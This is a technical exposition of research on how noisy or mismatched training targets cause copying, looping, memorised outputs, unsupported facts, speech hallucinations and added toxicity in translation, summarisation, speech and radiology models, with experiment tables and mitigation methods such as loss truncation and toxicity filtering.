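Khayrallah and Koehn started with a clean German–English corpus of about 83 million tokens per language, made up of parliamentary debates, news commentary and EU press releases. They added one kind of noise at a time, in amounts between 5% and 100% of the clean corpus, and kept all the clean pairs. They tested five kinds:

- shuffled sentences, where each source gets a random target from the same corpus
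- shuffled words, in either the source or the target
- the wrong language, with French in place of the German source or the English target
- untranslated sentences, with the German copied to the target side or the English copied to the source side
- short segments of at most two or five words, from material such as software manuals and film subtitles

They trained two systems on each mixture. The neural system was a recurrent network, a design that came before the transformer. The phrase-based system used an older statistical method that assembles translations from short phrases counted in the training data. The table shows their BLEU scores on news text. It leaves out the short segments, which are not really errors. Adding segments of up to five words, in amounts of up to 20%, raised the neural system's score by 0.4 to 0.8.

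| Added pairs | Neural, 5% added | Neural, 100% added | Phrase-based, 5% added | Phrase-based, 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 27.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Shuffled sentences | 26.5 | 25.3 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| Shuffled words, source | 26.9 | 25.5 | 24.0 | 23.7 |
| Shuffled words, target | 27.0 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 22.9 |
| French source | 26.9 | 26.8 | 24.0 | 23.8 |
| French target | 26.7 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
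| English copied to source | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| German copied to target | 17.6 | 3.2 | 23.8 | 21.1 |
| Raw ParaCrawl | 27.4 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 25.2 |

When German source sentences were copied to the target side, 5% of this noise lowered the neural system's score more than 100% of any other artificial kind. At 10%, the system scored 11.2, and 57% of its outputs were closer to the German source than to the English reference. At 20%, it scored 5.6, and 60% of its outputs were exact copies of the source. The phrase-based system never produced more than one exact copy. Copying English sentences to the source side did almost no harm, because the targets were still good English and the test never required the system to translate English.

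The French targets also followed a simple rule, yet they did far less damage. Even when French made up half of the training targets, only 6.7% of the neural system's outputs were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the subject matter. The pairs with French targets came from a different collection of EU publications, and the news sentences in the test looked more like the clean data. The system could therefore learn to write French for one kind of input and English for another, much as in the example of the invented shop whose greetings were all in capitals. It couldn't separate the copied pairs this way, because Khayrallah and Koehn made them from the clean corpus.

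Adding as much raw ParaCrawl as clean data lowered the neural system's score by 9.9 BLEU. The unrelated pairs in ParaCrawl can hardly account for this drop, since adding shuffled pairs equal to half the clean corpus lowered the score by only 1.1. Untranslated sentences and pairs with German on both sides made up about 14% of the audited sample, and they probably caused most of the drop. The phrase-based system gained 1.2 BLEU from the same data, presumably because it learned useful new phrases.

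### Why copying takes over

Shuffled pairs are mismatched almost at random, so no single wrong target competes with the correct translation. The shuffled targets are also fluent English, so the model still learns to write English from them.

Copied pairs are mismatched in a consistent way. Even at the 5% level, where one training pair in 21 is a copy, a model can give a copy of a long sentence a higher probability than any single good translation. To see how beam search reaches such copies, Ott and colleagues measured the probability of each token in a copy. The first token was unlikely, but after about three tokens the rest of the copy was almost certain.

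Suppose, for example, that a copy's first token has a probability of 0.05 and each of the next 19 tokens has a probability of 0.99. The whole copy then has a probability of $0.05 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 0.041$. Suppose also that the model starts to translate with a probability of 0.95, and that each of the 20 tokens in the best translation then has a probability of 0.8, because there are other good ways to phrase it. That translation has a probability of $0.95 \times 0.8^{20} \approx 0.011$. Greedy decoding picks the translation's first token, which is far more likely than the copy's, so it never produces the copy. Beam search keeps several beginnings, and if the copy's first token is among them, it outputs the copy because the whole copy is more probable than the translation.

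Wider beams are more likely to find copies. Ott and colleagues' English–French system copied 2.6% of sentences with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20, although at most 2.0% of its training pairs were copies. They then took a small English–German corpus without copies, replaced some targets with their source sentences, and trained systems on it. Replacing 1% of the targets lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU with a beam of 20. Replacing 10% cut the score by more than half at every beam width except 1 (greedy decoding).

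The systems also learned to produce partial copies, although the only copies in the training data were exact. When Ott and colleagues sampled from models trained with little copy noise, exact copies were rarer than in the training data, but exact and partial copies together matched the rate of copying there.

Ott and colleagues discovered the problem by plotting the probability of sampled translations against their BLEU scores. One cluster with very high probability and very low BLEU consisted of untranslated English. On another English–German corpus, filtering the training data and discarding any finished translation that shared at least half its words with the source together raised BLEU by 0.5. Copies are also fairly easy to find before training. In *Detecting Various Types of Noise for Neural Machine Translation*, Herold, Rosendahl and colleagues (2022) found that automatic language identification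 told untranslated German–English pairs from clean ones with 97% accuracy, whereas no method they tried exceeded 76% on shuffled pairs.

Copying also got worse during training. In Khayrallah and Koehn's experiment, translation quality on the development data first improved and then collapsed, which they interpret as overfitting to the copied pairs. They point out that the training loss measures how well the model predicts each token given the correct preceding tokens, while BLEU measures the output of beam search. A model can therefore lower its loss by getting better at predicting the next token of a copy, even as its translations get worse.

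The design of phrase-based systems suggests why they resisted the copied sentences. A copied sentence adds entries such as "Zug" → "Zug" to the system's phrase table, where they compete with the more common "Zug" → "train". They compete separately for each phrase, so copying one phrase does little to make copying the next more likely. The system also scores each candidate with a model of the target language, and its developers tune the balance between these scores on clean translations. The target-language model also learns from the copied German, so this protection should weaken as the copies increase, which fits the loss of 2.9 BLEU at the 100% level.

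### Repeated sources and repeated targets

Copying is easy to notice, because the output is in the wrong language. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, studied errors that are harder to spot. They trained small transformers with 42 million parameters on 160,000 German–English pairs from a corpus of talks. To this they added 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the total, mostly with text from the larger WMT corpus. None of the added targets had anything to do with its source. The mixtures differed only in whether the sources and targets repeated:

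- **Varied sources, varied targets:** 21,000 different sources, each with a different target. This is close to random shuffling.
- **Varied sources, repeated targets:** 21,000 different sources that share 21 targets, each used 1,000 times.
- **Repeated sources, varied targets:** 21 sources, each appearing 1,000 times with a different target every time.
- **Repeated sources, repeated targets:** 21 fixed pairs, each appearing 1,000 times.

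They tested each model on the usual test set of talks and on 21 probe sentences. The probes were the source sentences repeated in two of the training mixtures. Models trained on the other mixtures had not seen them. The table gives the German–English results, with looping and recited outputs counted out of 21.

| Added pairs | BLEU, usual test set | BLEU, probes against correct translations | Looping outputs | Recited training targets |
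|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Varied sources, varied targets | 33.8 | 12.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Varied sources, repeated targets | 33.3 | 12.8 | 1 | 8 |
| Repeated sources, varied targets | 34.0 | 0.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | 33.9 | 0.4 | – | 21 |

Repeated sources with varied targets made the model loop on 16 of the 21 probes. For a German sentence about an unpleasant situation, it produced a string of phrases about the US and the past without making a point. Raunak and colleagues suggest that training on such pairs makes the part of the network that generates the output unstable, but they did not test this explanation directly. Word frequencies in the data may be a simpler explanation. A source paired with 1,000 unrelated targets doesn't help the model predict the next word, so the model minimises its loss by predicting whatever is common in English.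 The most probable continuation is then often another common phrase, including one it has just used.

When the noise paired varied sources with repeated targets, the model output training sentences for eight of the previously unseen probes. It translated the sentence about the unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". Each of the 21 repeated targets made up nearly 5% of the noise, which could make a repeated target more probable than any single correct translation for inputs that resembled the noise.

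With fixed pairs, the model reproduced all 21 wrong targets word for word, but the damage seems to have been limited to the sentences it had memorised. When both sources and targets varied, the model neither looped nor recited targets, but it still invented unrelated translations for seven of the 21 probes. This is consistent with the finding that random errors cancel, because they can cancel only where there are also correct examples, and every added pair of this kind of text had a wrong target.

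The choice of test data also explains why the damage did not show up in the usual score. The test set consisted of talks, like the clean training data, while the errors occurred on text from another corpus. The largest drop on the test set was 0.4 BLEU, and three of the four noisy models scored slightly higher than the clean one. A developer who checked only this test set would have missed that one model looped on three quarters of the probes.

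The pattern was similar but weaker in the English–German direction. After training on repeated sources with varied targets, the model looped on ten of the 21 probes. After training on varied sources with repeated targets, it recited only two training sentences. The exact rates mean little with so few probes, but the contrast between looping and reciting appeared in both directions.

### Memorised pairs

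Raunak and colleagues also found a connection between memorisation and hallucination without adding any noise. They trained ten models, each on a different random subset of the corpus of talks. For each pair, they compared how closely the models trained on it reproduced the target with how closely the other models did. A large difference meant that the models trained on the pair had memorised it, because the others could not work out the target from similar examples.

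They then took the 100 most memorised pairs and 100 random ones, and added 30 different common words, one at a time, to the start of each source sentence. They counted a hallucination if the model had translated the original sentence reasonably well but its new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. This happened at least once for 51 of the memorised sentences and for only one of the random sentences. In total, there were 431 hallucinations for the memorised sentences and 1 for the random ones.

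The gap shrank to 42 against 2 when they measured memorisation with BLEU, and to 8 against 4 when they counted only exact matches with the target. Many of the memorised pairs were also unusual rather than mismatched, such as a German sentence that repeats "mjam" four times and has "gobble" four times as its target. The experiment therefore shows that memorised pairs make a model fragile, but it doesn't show that the pairs a model memorises are bad ones.

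### When a model writes new training data

Translation developers often use one model's output to train another, which can pass on the first model's errors. In sequence-level knowledge distillation, a large teacher model translates the source side of a corpus, and a smaller student learns from the teacher's translations instead of the original targets. In back-translation, a model creates new training pairs by translating text that exists in only one language.

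Raunak and colleagues used their noisy models for both purposes and searched the results for hallucinations. Their automatic detector checked only the 1% of pairs whose two sides were least similar in meaning, and flagged translations that repeated phrases or that the model had also produced for another source sentence.

| Noise in the model's training data | Flagged in distillation (160,000 pairs) | Flagged in back-translation (1 million pairs) |
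|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | not reported |
| Varied sources, varied targets | 119 | 5,009 |
| Varied sources, repeated targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated sources, varied targets | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | 136 | 12 |

The detector flagged 41 pairs in the original corpus, so distillation increased the number of flagged pairs even when the teacher's training data had no added noise. Of the noise patterns added, only repeated targets with varied sources made a large further difference.

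In back-translation, that pattern probably did more harm than the table shows. The detector could flag at most 10,000 of the million pairs, because it looked only at the least similar 1%. A count without this limit found 176,184 translations that were identical to the model's translation of some other sentence, compared with 67 for repeated sources with varied targets. The low counts for repeated sources do not prove that those models were safe, because the detector missed many looping outputs and the new text rarely contained the 21 sentences that triggered the errors.

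Raunak and colleagues did not train new models on this output, but Dankers and Raunak (2025) did in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. They used much larger corpora of 12 to 48 million pairs, in five translation directions, and added no artificial noise. They compared each of these student models with a model of the same size trained on the original targets.

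The students translated better on average but had more of the serious faults. Dankers and Raunak counted cases in which a model produced the complete training target when given at most three quarters of the source. As a share of the targets a model reproduced exactly, these cases were 57% more common in the students. This is surprising because the students' training data included only about 18% of the original targets, the ones the teacher had reproduced word for word. Looping was 31% more common on average, although it did not increase for Polish–English. It remained rare, rising from 0.014% to 0.021% of translations for English–German.

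Distillation also removed errors. The teacher seldom reproduced the targets of the worst pairs, so the students learned from cleaner ones. On those pairs, the students' translations scored higher in an automatic quality check than those of either the teacher or the comparison model. This fits the contrast between random and structured mismatch, because a teacher is unlikely to repeat an isolated wrong target but can pass on a pattern such as looping.

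Dankers and Raunak found that the students looped less when the teacher used beam search instead of greedy decoding, so a wider beam can reduce looping even though it makes copying worse. They also trained the teacher briefly on 500,000 pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly as in the corpus. This cut looping in the students by 59% and left BLEU almost unchanged. The same amount of extra training on random pairs did not reduce looping.

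### Language models fine-tuned to translate

These experiments used dedicated translation models trained from scratch, and the models in the tests with artificial noise were small by current standards. A large language model has usually learned a good deal about both languages in pretraining, so a few wrong pairs in fine-tuning may have less effect on it.

The closest replication of the shuffling test supports this. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes English–French experiments in which 20% to 40% of the targets were unrelated sentences. Llama-2 7B scored 52.0 BLEU after fine-tuning on clean pairs and 50.4 with 40% noise. The much smaller Qwen2-0.5B fell from 44.8 to 42.7. Both scored slightly lower at 30% noise than at 40%, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. GPT-2, an older model that could hardly translate, fell from 5.1 to 1.8.

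The same models were less robust when the errors could not vary. In a sentiment task with two labels, each example has only one possible wrong label. Flipping 40% of the labels cut Qwen2's accuracy from 94% to 58% and Llama-2's from 94% to 85%.

Filtering real web data gave mixed results. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters mainly on English text and then on parallel data in Chinese, Indonesian and English. For comparison, they removed low-quality pairs, which cut the Indonesian data from 54 million pairs to 16 million and the Chinese data from 34 million to 25 million. The filtering changed BLEU by 0.3 or less in three of the four translation directions, but raised the English-to-Chinese score from 9.6 to 24.2.

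That gap disappeared when the prompt included five example translations, with scores of 32.6 without filtering and 32.3 with it. The unfiltered model could evidently translate into Chinese, but often failed to without examples. Qorib and colleagues conclude that language models of this size are quite resilient to noisy data. They trained each model only once, so the English–Chinese gap could be partly due to chance.

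Neither study isolated copied or repeated targets, so it is unclear whether a large pretrained model would start copying as readily as Khayrallah and Koehn's network. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested another structured error in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, using Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on very small sets of pairs. With clean data, 32 pairs were enough for the model to match or beat general chat models of similar size at translation. To introduce the error, they replaced the German targets in a set of 1,024 English–German pairs with word-by-word translations.

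The model learned to translate word for word, and did so in other translation directions too. It translated a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying" as "The find I honestly said very annoying", and did the same with Chinese sentences. Whole-sentence machine translations with ordinary mistakes did less harm, and so did errors on the source side. Some damage was visible after training on just 32 pairs.

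Word-by-word targets in Hausa, a West African language that hardly appears in Llama-2's pretraining data, also had a weaker effect. Zhu and colleagues think the model did not know Hausa well enough to recognise and imitate the flaw. If so, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to some structured errors, because it can detect patterns a weaker model would miss.

Correct pairs can also teach an unintended rule. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on translations into English and then asked it to translate out of English, it often repeated the source sentence. Its training targets were all in English, though none were meant to be copies, and the model seems to have learned to output English whatever the instruction said.

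## Targets that say more than their inputs

Unlike the unrelated targets in shuffled translation data, a target such as the headline about the Leeds bakery is good except for the details missing from its input. A model trained on such targets learns the task, but it also learns to add similar details that are missing from its input.

True targets can teach a model to write falsehoods. If 30% of the headlines in a news dataset end with a phrase such as "on Thursday", but the articles never mention the day, the loss is lowest for a model that adds a day to 30% of its headlines and picks each day as often as it occurs in the data. With five equally common working days, about four in five of the days it adds will be wrong, even though every training headline was right. Under greedy decoding, the model would never add a day if 30% of the training headlines had one, but would always add one if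 60% did.

### News summaries

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied this problem in XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the article's introductory sentence, written by a journalist, so the rest of the article may never repeat a full name or year given there. For 500 articles, three annotators marked unsupported words in the journalist's sentence and in the summaries of four models. The table gives the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

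| Summary written by | Any unsupported content | Added facts | Misstated facts from the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| Recurrent network | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |

The models added facts nearly as often as the journalists did, which is what training on these targets rewards. They misstated facts from the article more than twice as often as the journalists, so the training data can't explain all their errors. Maynez and colleagues attributed the misstatements to the models' poor understanding of the articles.

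Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the models' unsupported summaries were true. Over 90% of the added facts were wrong. For an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, one model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the election. Another correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not mention, but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin". Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

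Researchers disagreed about whether a summary may include true facts from outside the article, and Maynez and colleagues thought it may. The summarization models of the time had little background knowledge by current standards, and a current model would presumably get more of the added details right. But background knowledge can't supply a detail that first became public the day the article appeared.

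The usual automatic score, ROUGE, did little to reveal the problem. It measures word overlap with the reference summary, so a model can score higher by adding the same unsupported details as the journalist. Its correlation with the annotators' judgements of whether the article supported a summary was at most 0.20, compared with 0.43 for a model that predicts whether one text follows from another.

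### Restaurant descriptions

In table-to-text generation, a system turns a list of facts into sentences, which makes it easier to compare input and target. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) uses the E2E dataset, in which crowd workers described restaurants from lists of up to eight attributes. One list was for Cotto, a riverside coffee shop with prices under £20, but a worker left out the price and wrote that the shop was in the city centre. By an earlier estimate, up to 40% of the data had such omissions or additions.

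Dušek and colleagues corrected the inputs rather than the descriptions. A script searched each description for the facts it stated and rewrote the input list to match, which is far easier to automate than rewriting the description. A manual check found errors in about 4% of the facts. They then trained a small recurrent generator on four versions of the data. The table gives the generator's error rate, which is the number of added, missing and wrong facts relative to the number of facts in the input. The reranker is an extra component that picks the candidate output whose facts best match the input.

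| Training data | Errors without reranker | Errors with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only added facts corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% |
| Only missing facts corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Everything corrected | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Correcting the data helped more than adding the reranker. The improvement did not show up in BLEU, which went from 66.4 to 66.2 with the reranker while the error rate fell by 97%.

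The generator mainly left facts out, whereas the news summaries mainly added them. Without the reranker, missing facts accounted for 15.77 of the 15.94 percentage points and added facts for only 0.06, possibly because leaving out a fact shortens the text, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Accuracy may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the corrections also raised the number of distinct inputs in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362. A second type of generator, which performed poorly on this dataset in general, improved only from 31.5% to 29.4%.

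### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

News articles don't come with a list of facts to correct, but Kang and Hashimoto proposed a method that doesn't need one. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large news dataset, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would see. One headline announced that a Microsoft upgrade would be available on Thursday, but the text did not mention the day. A model trained in the ordinary way had an average loss of 34.3 on the headlines with unsupported facts and 20.5 on the others.

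Their method, loss truncation, assumes that the examples with the highest loss are the unsupported ones. It has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way. Early losses reveal little about which examples are bad, and even an unsupported headline can teach fluent writing.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold $\tau$ that a chosen fraction $c$ of them exceed. Update it every 10,000 examples.
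3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the threshold, so that it no longer changes the model.

If $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on an example, the truncated loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LT}} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L} & \text{if } \mathcal{L} < \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The method also has a theoretical guarantee. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the model's outputs and the reference texts, which is 0 if nobody could tell them apart and 1 if a perfect judge always could. Kang and Hashimoto proved that

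$$d^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{kept}} \,\|\, p_\theta) + 2c + c^2,$$

where $p_{\mathrm{kept}}$ is the distribution of the data that remains. If a model gives zero probability to a tenth of the targets but fits the rest perfectly, truncation with $c = 0.1$ guarantees that $d$ is at most 0.46, even though the ordinary loss is infinite. But the guarantee is empty once $c$ exceeds about 0.41, because the right-hand side is then above 1, and the experiments on Gigaword used $c = 0.6$.

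Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search. However, Kang and Hashimoto also sampled many headlines from the truncated model and chose only from the tenth with the lowest loss. They did not try this selection on the ordinary model, so the ratings don't show how much of the gain came from truncation.

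The main weakness is that an unusual but correct target can also have a high loss. With $c = 0.6$ and only 35% of headlines unsupported, the method must drop at least 38% of the supported ones too. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that it favours headlines that are easy to predict.

Some unsupported targets are also easy to predict. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) describes medical summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Some of them contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that the input lacks, and models trained on them learned to write the phrase with wrong dates. Once a model has learned the phrase, only the date adds much to the loss. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 120 months in 10 years, the date adds $\log 120 \approx 4.8$. A rare drug name that the input supports adds 6.9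 if the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. Loss truncation, which drops the examples with the highest loss, would then tend to drop the correct summary first.

The same applies to copied translations. In the earlier beam search example, the copy has a loss of about 3.2 and the best translation has a loss of about 4.5. Loss truncation therefore works better for scattered errors than for structured ones, which have low loss once the model has learned the rule behind them.

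Flores and Cohan tested the method on five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. They counted an output as a hallucination if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition that was not in the input, even if that detail was true. They also tried removing unsupported material before training, by deleting either the sentence that contained it or the whole pair.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Sentences deleted | Pairs dropped |
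|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi (medical) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET (general) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

Loss truncation helped on every dataset, but often only slightly. The losses of supported and unsupported targets overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. In XSum, names and numbers that the article supported even had a higher average loss (1.35) than unsupported ones (0.95). Basing the threshold only on the loss for names and numbers halved the Cochrane rate to 20.6% but left XSum at 75.5%.

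Dropping pairs can also remove most of the training data. It left only 245 of the 3,568 Cochrane training pairs, while deleting sentences kept 3,479. The small gains on XSum may have another cause. Flores and Cohan started from a model already trained on the uncleaned XSum data, so training on the cleaned pairs had to undo behaviour the model had already learned.

### Speaker names and speech that nobody spoke

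Radford, Kim and colleagues trained OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, cut into 30-second segments (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Many transcripts included the speaker's name, which a listener can rarely work out from 30 seconds of audio. During development, Whisper models inserted plausible names that were almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues report that briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without speaker labels removed this behaviour, but they give no figures.

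The remedy probably worked because the remaining transcripts still paired the same kind of speech with only the words spoken, so each one trained the model not to add a name.

Whisper also often outputs a sentence when a recording contains no speech, and this behaviour is harder to remove. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave a later version, large-v3, 301,317 clips of noise, silence and other sounds without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs, and others credited subtitles to a volunteer group. Barański and colleagues trace such phrases to the video transcripts in the training data. A video's subtitles may well thank the viewer or credit the subtitler while only music is playing.

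The decoding method again affected how often the habit appeared. When Barański and colleagues added sounds before or after real speech, they detected hallucinations in 19.5% of transcripts with greedy decoding and 28.2% with a beam size of five. The share of these hallucinations that contained a stock phrase rose from 25% to 53%. Wider beams find copied sentences in a similar way.

Whisper is still widely used, and developers train other speech models on its transcripts after filtering out the hallucinated ones. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) argues that models trained on the filtered transcripts will still hallucinate. The filtered data contains almost no silent clips with an empty target, so a new model never learns to write nothing when a clip is silent. This is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any model trained on filtered transcripts.

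Adding silent clips with empty targets can make a model less likely to write anything, even when someone is speaking. One Malaysian version of Whisper, whose training data included such clips, wrote words for only 16.7% of silent recordings, compared with 59.5% for the model it came from. But it also recovered only 41% of spoken phrases, down from 68%.

Zolkepli therefore gave the model both kinds of example. He generated 22,845 clips of a synthetic voice speaking phrases from lists of Whisper's common hallucinations, and fine-tuned large-v3 with and without the clips in 33 matched pairs of runs. For the best version, the model trained with the clips wrote words over speechless audio less often in 31 pairs and recovered more spoken phrases in 32.

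| Measure | Original large-v3 | Best fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Words written for silent clips | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words written for real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Character error rate across 58 languages | 0.305 | 0.398 |

The silent test had only 42 clips, so 2.4% is a single clip. Adding the spoken clips also cut the share of empty targets from 77% to 47%, so ordinary speech might have had a similar effect, and the experiment can't show that the choice of phrases mattered. The last row shows worse results in other languages, which would not have shown up in an English test.

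### Comparisons with X-rays the model never saw

Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and their reports contain phrases such as "unchanged" or "increased since the previous study". Developers have used these reports as targets for models that receive only the current image. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) identified such reports as the reason models refer to earlier examinations they were never given.

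*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) measured the effect of removing the comparisons. Before the removal, 43.0% of the generated reports referred to an earlier examination. After the researchers deleted every sentence with such a reference from the training reports and retrained the model, these hallucinations fell by 99.8%. The model's clinical accuracy score fell by 4.0%, probably because many of the deleted sentences also described something visible in the image.

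Rewriting can keep that information. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), GPT-4 labelled each line of a report by how much it depended on earlier examinations. GPT-4 then rewrote the lines that partly depended on them, and the researchers left out the lines that depended on them entirely.

The problem persisted in 2025. *RA-RRG* (2025) compared a system built on short key phrases with two models trained on full sentences from reports. The word "prior" appeared in 1.0% of the key-phrase system's reports, compared with 7.7% and 24.3% for the other two models. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) gives examples from a trained version of Google's medical model MedGemma-4B. The model had no access to any earlier image, but it reported an "interval increase" in the fluid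 around both lungs, which a doctor would read as a sign that the patient was getting worse.

An input can also contain a detail too fine for the model to make out, which is similar to the model not knowing a fact. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, studied this with small models that describe photographs. They turned each training caption into questions, had the model answer each one several times, and treated a detail as unknown if more than 20% of the answers were wrong. Google's Gemini then edited the unknown details out of the caption, for example changing "three limousines" to "vehicles".

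They fine-tuned LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model, on the original captions and on the edited ones, and human judges checked its descriptions of 20 images. With the edited captions, the share of statements that contradicted the image fell from 33.4% to 17.1%. The descriptions also became about half as long and covered 31.8% of the reference details, down from 48.1%. Deleting sentences without regard to what the model could see, or asking Gemini to simplify the captions generally, gave a worse balance between accuracy and detail.

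## Toxic words added by translation systems

Translation systems sometimes add toxic language that has no counterpart in the source sentence, which researchers call added toxicity. Even one added word can do more damage than a wrong date in a headline. In one test, a Meta translation system turned the English sentence "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into a Catalan sentence that called the child a bastard. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) explains that the term does not cover insults that are deleted or left untranslated.

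A mismatched training pair can teach a translation system to add toxic words. Suppose a film character says "Get out, you idiot!" and the German subtitle is only "Raus!" ("Get out!"). If a system learns to translate German into English from this pair, its training example has a harmless source and an insult in the target. Training on the same pair from English into German teaches the system to leave insults out. Developers of multilingual systems often train on each pair in both directions, so one pair can cause both faults.

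Rare words carry the greatest risk. Suppose a system has seen "gangly" in only 20 training pairs. In 16 of them, the translators chose a correct word, using eight different words twice each. The other four all contain the same insult. Each correct word has a probability of 10% and the insult has 20%, so even greedy decoding picks the insult. Common insults fit this pattern well because the same few words recur in many different sentences.

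### Toxic targets in the training data

*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta built NLLB-200, a translation system for 202 languages. The team searched its training data for pairs with toxic words on only one side and read a sample of the results. A "great proportion" of the sample were mismatched pairs, though the paper gives no exact share. Usually one side left out the toxic content completely, and less often it toned the content down. In several languages, subtitle collections had more potential toxicity than other sources. The sample contained only pairs that the search had flagged, so it doesn't show how common mismatched pairs are in the training data as a whole.

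*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) traces some toxic outputs to specific reference translations. In M2M, an earlier family of multilingual models, more than one in eight hallucinated translations into Tamil contained toxic text. Models of different sizes produced the same toxic text for several different source sentences, and the web data used to build the training set contained reference translations identical to it. A smaller model distilled from the largest one also produced this text. This resembles the experiment in which a model trained on varied sources with repeated targets produced those targets for sentences it had never seen.

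### Detecting toxicity with word lists

The No Language Left Behind team searched for toxicity with word lists in 200 languages. Professional translators built these lists from an English one of profanities, insults, slurs and sexual terms, and could add about forty items of their own. The detector flags any sentence that contains a listed word or short phrase. It matches only whole words, so it ignores the vulgar word inside "bass".

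The team tested the detector on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. When it flagged any English comment with at least one listed item, it caught 71% of the toxic comments, and 63% of the comments it flagged were toxic. When it required at least two items, 88% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 20% of the toxic comments. The team used NLLB-200 to translate the comments into other languages. Across the languages with reasonably good translations, the one-item detector caught an average of 23% of the toxic comments. Some of that drop may be because the translations softened the originals.

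Word lists have other known faults. They miss insults made of ordinary words and flag innocent uses of ambiguous ones, such as "prick" in a sentence about a needle or the name of a body part in a health article. Whole-word matching works badly in languages that don't separate words with spaces, such as Burmese and Chinese. Because most of the lists started as translations from American English, they can lack local insults. The lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, partly because some languages have many forms of each word. A higher count of toxic words in one language may therefore only reflect a longer list.

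### Filtering pairs with unbalanced toxicity

The team did not want to remove every toxic sentence from the training data, because a system must be able to translate insults that are in the source. Their filter drops a pair only if one side has at least two more listed toxic items than the other. They chose this threshold because the detector is more precise when it finds several items. Back-translated web text was the one exception to their focus on added toxicity, because so much of it was pornographic or toxic.

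To test the filter, the team added it to a larger set of data filters and trained separate systems for ten translation directions, with and without the whole set. The table gives the results for translation out of English. The quality score, chrF++, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a reference translation, mainly in short sequences of characters.

| English into | Training pairs (millions) | chrF++ | Toxic items in output |
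|---|---|---|---|
| Samoan | 7.3 → 3.8 | 48.7 → 49.4 | 33 → 22 |
| Southern Sotho | 10.2 → 6.2 | 44.4 → 44.4 | 9 → 6 |
| Twi | 7.1 → 2.9 | 35.7 → 36.7 | 138 → 136 |
| Umbundu | 1.2 → 0.8 | 13.1 → 23.3 | 1 → 0 |
| Venetian | 8.1 → 3.8 | 37.7 → 40.6 | 14 → 22 |

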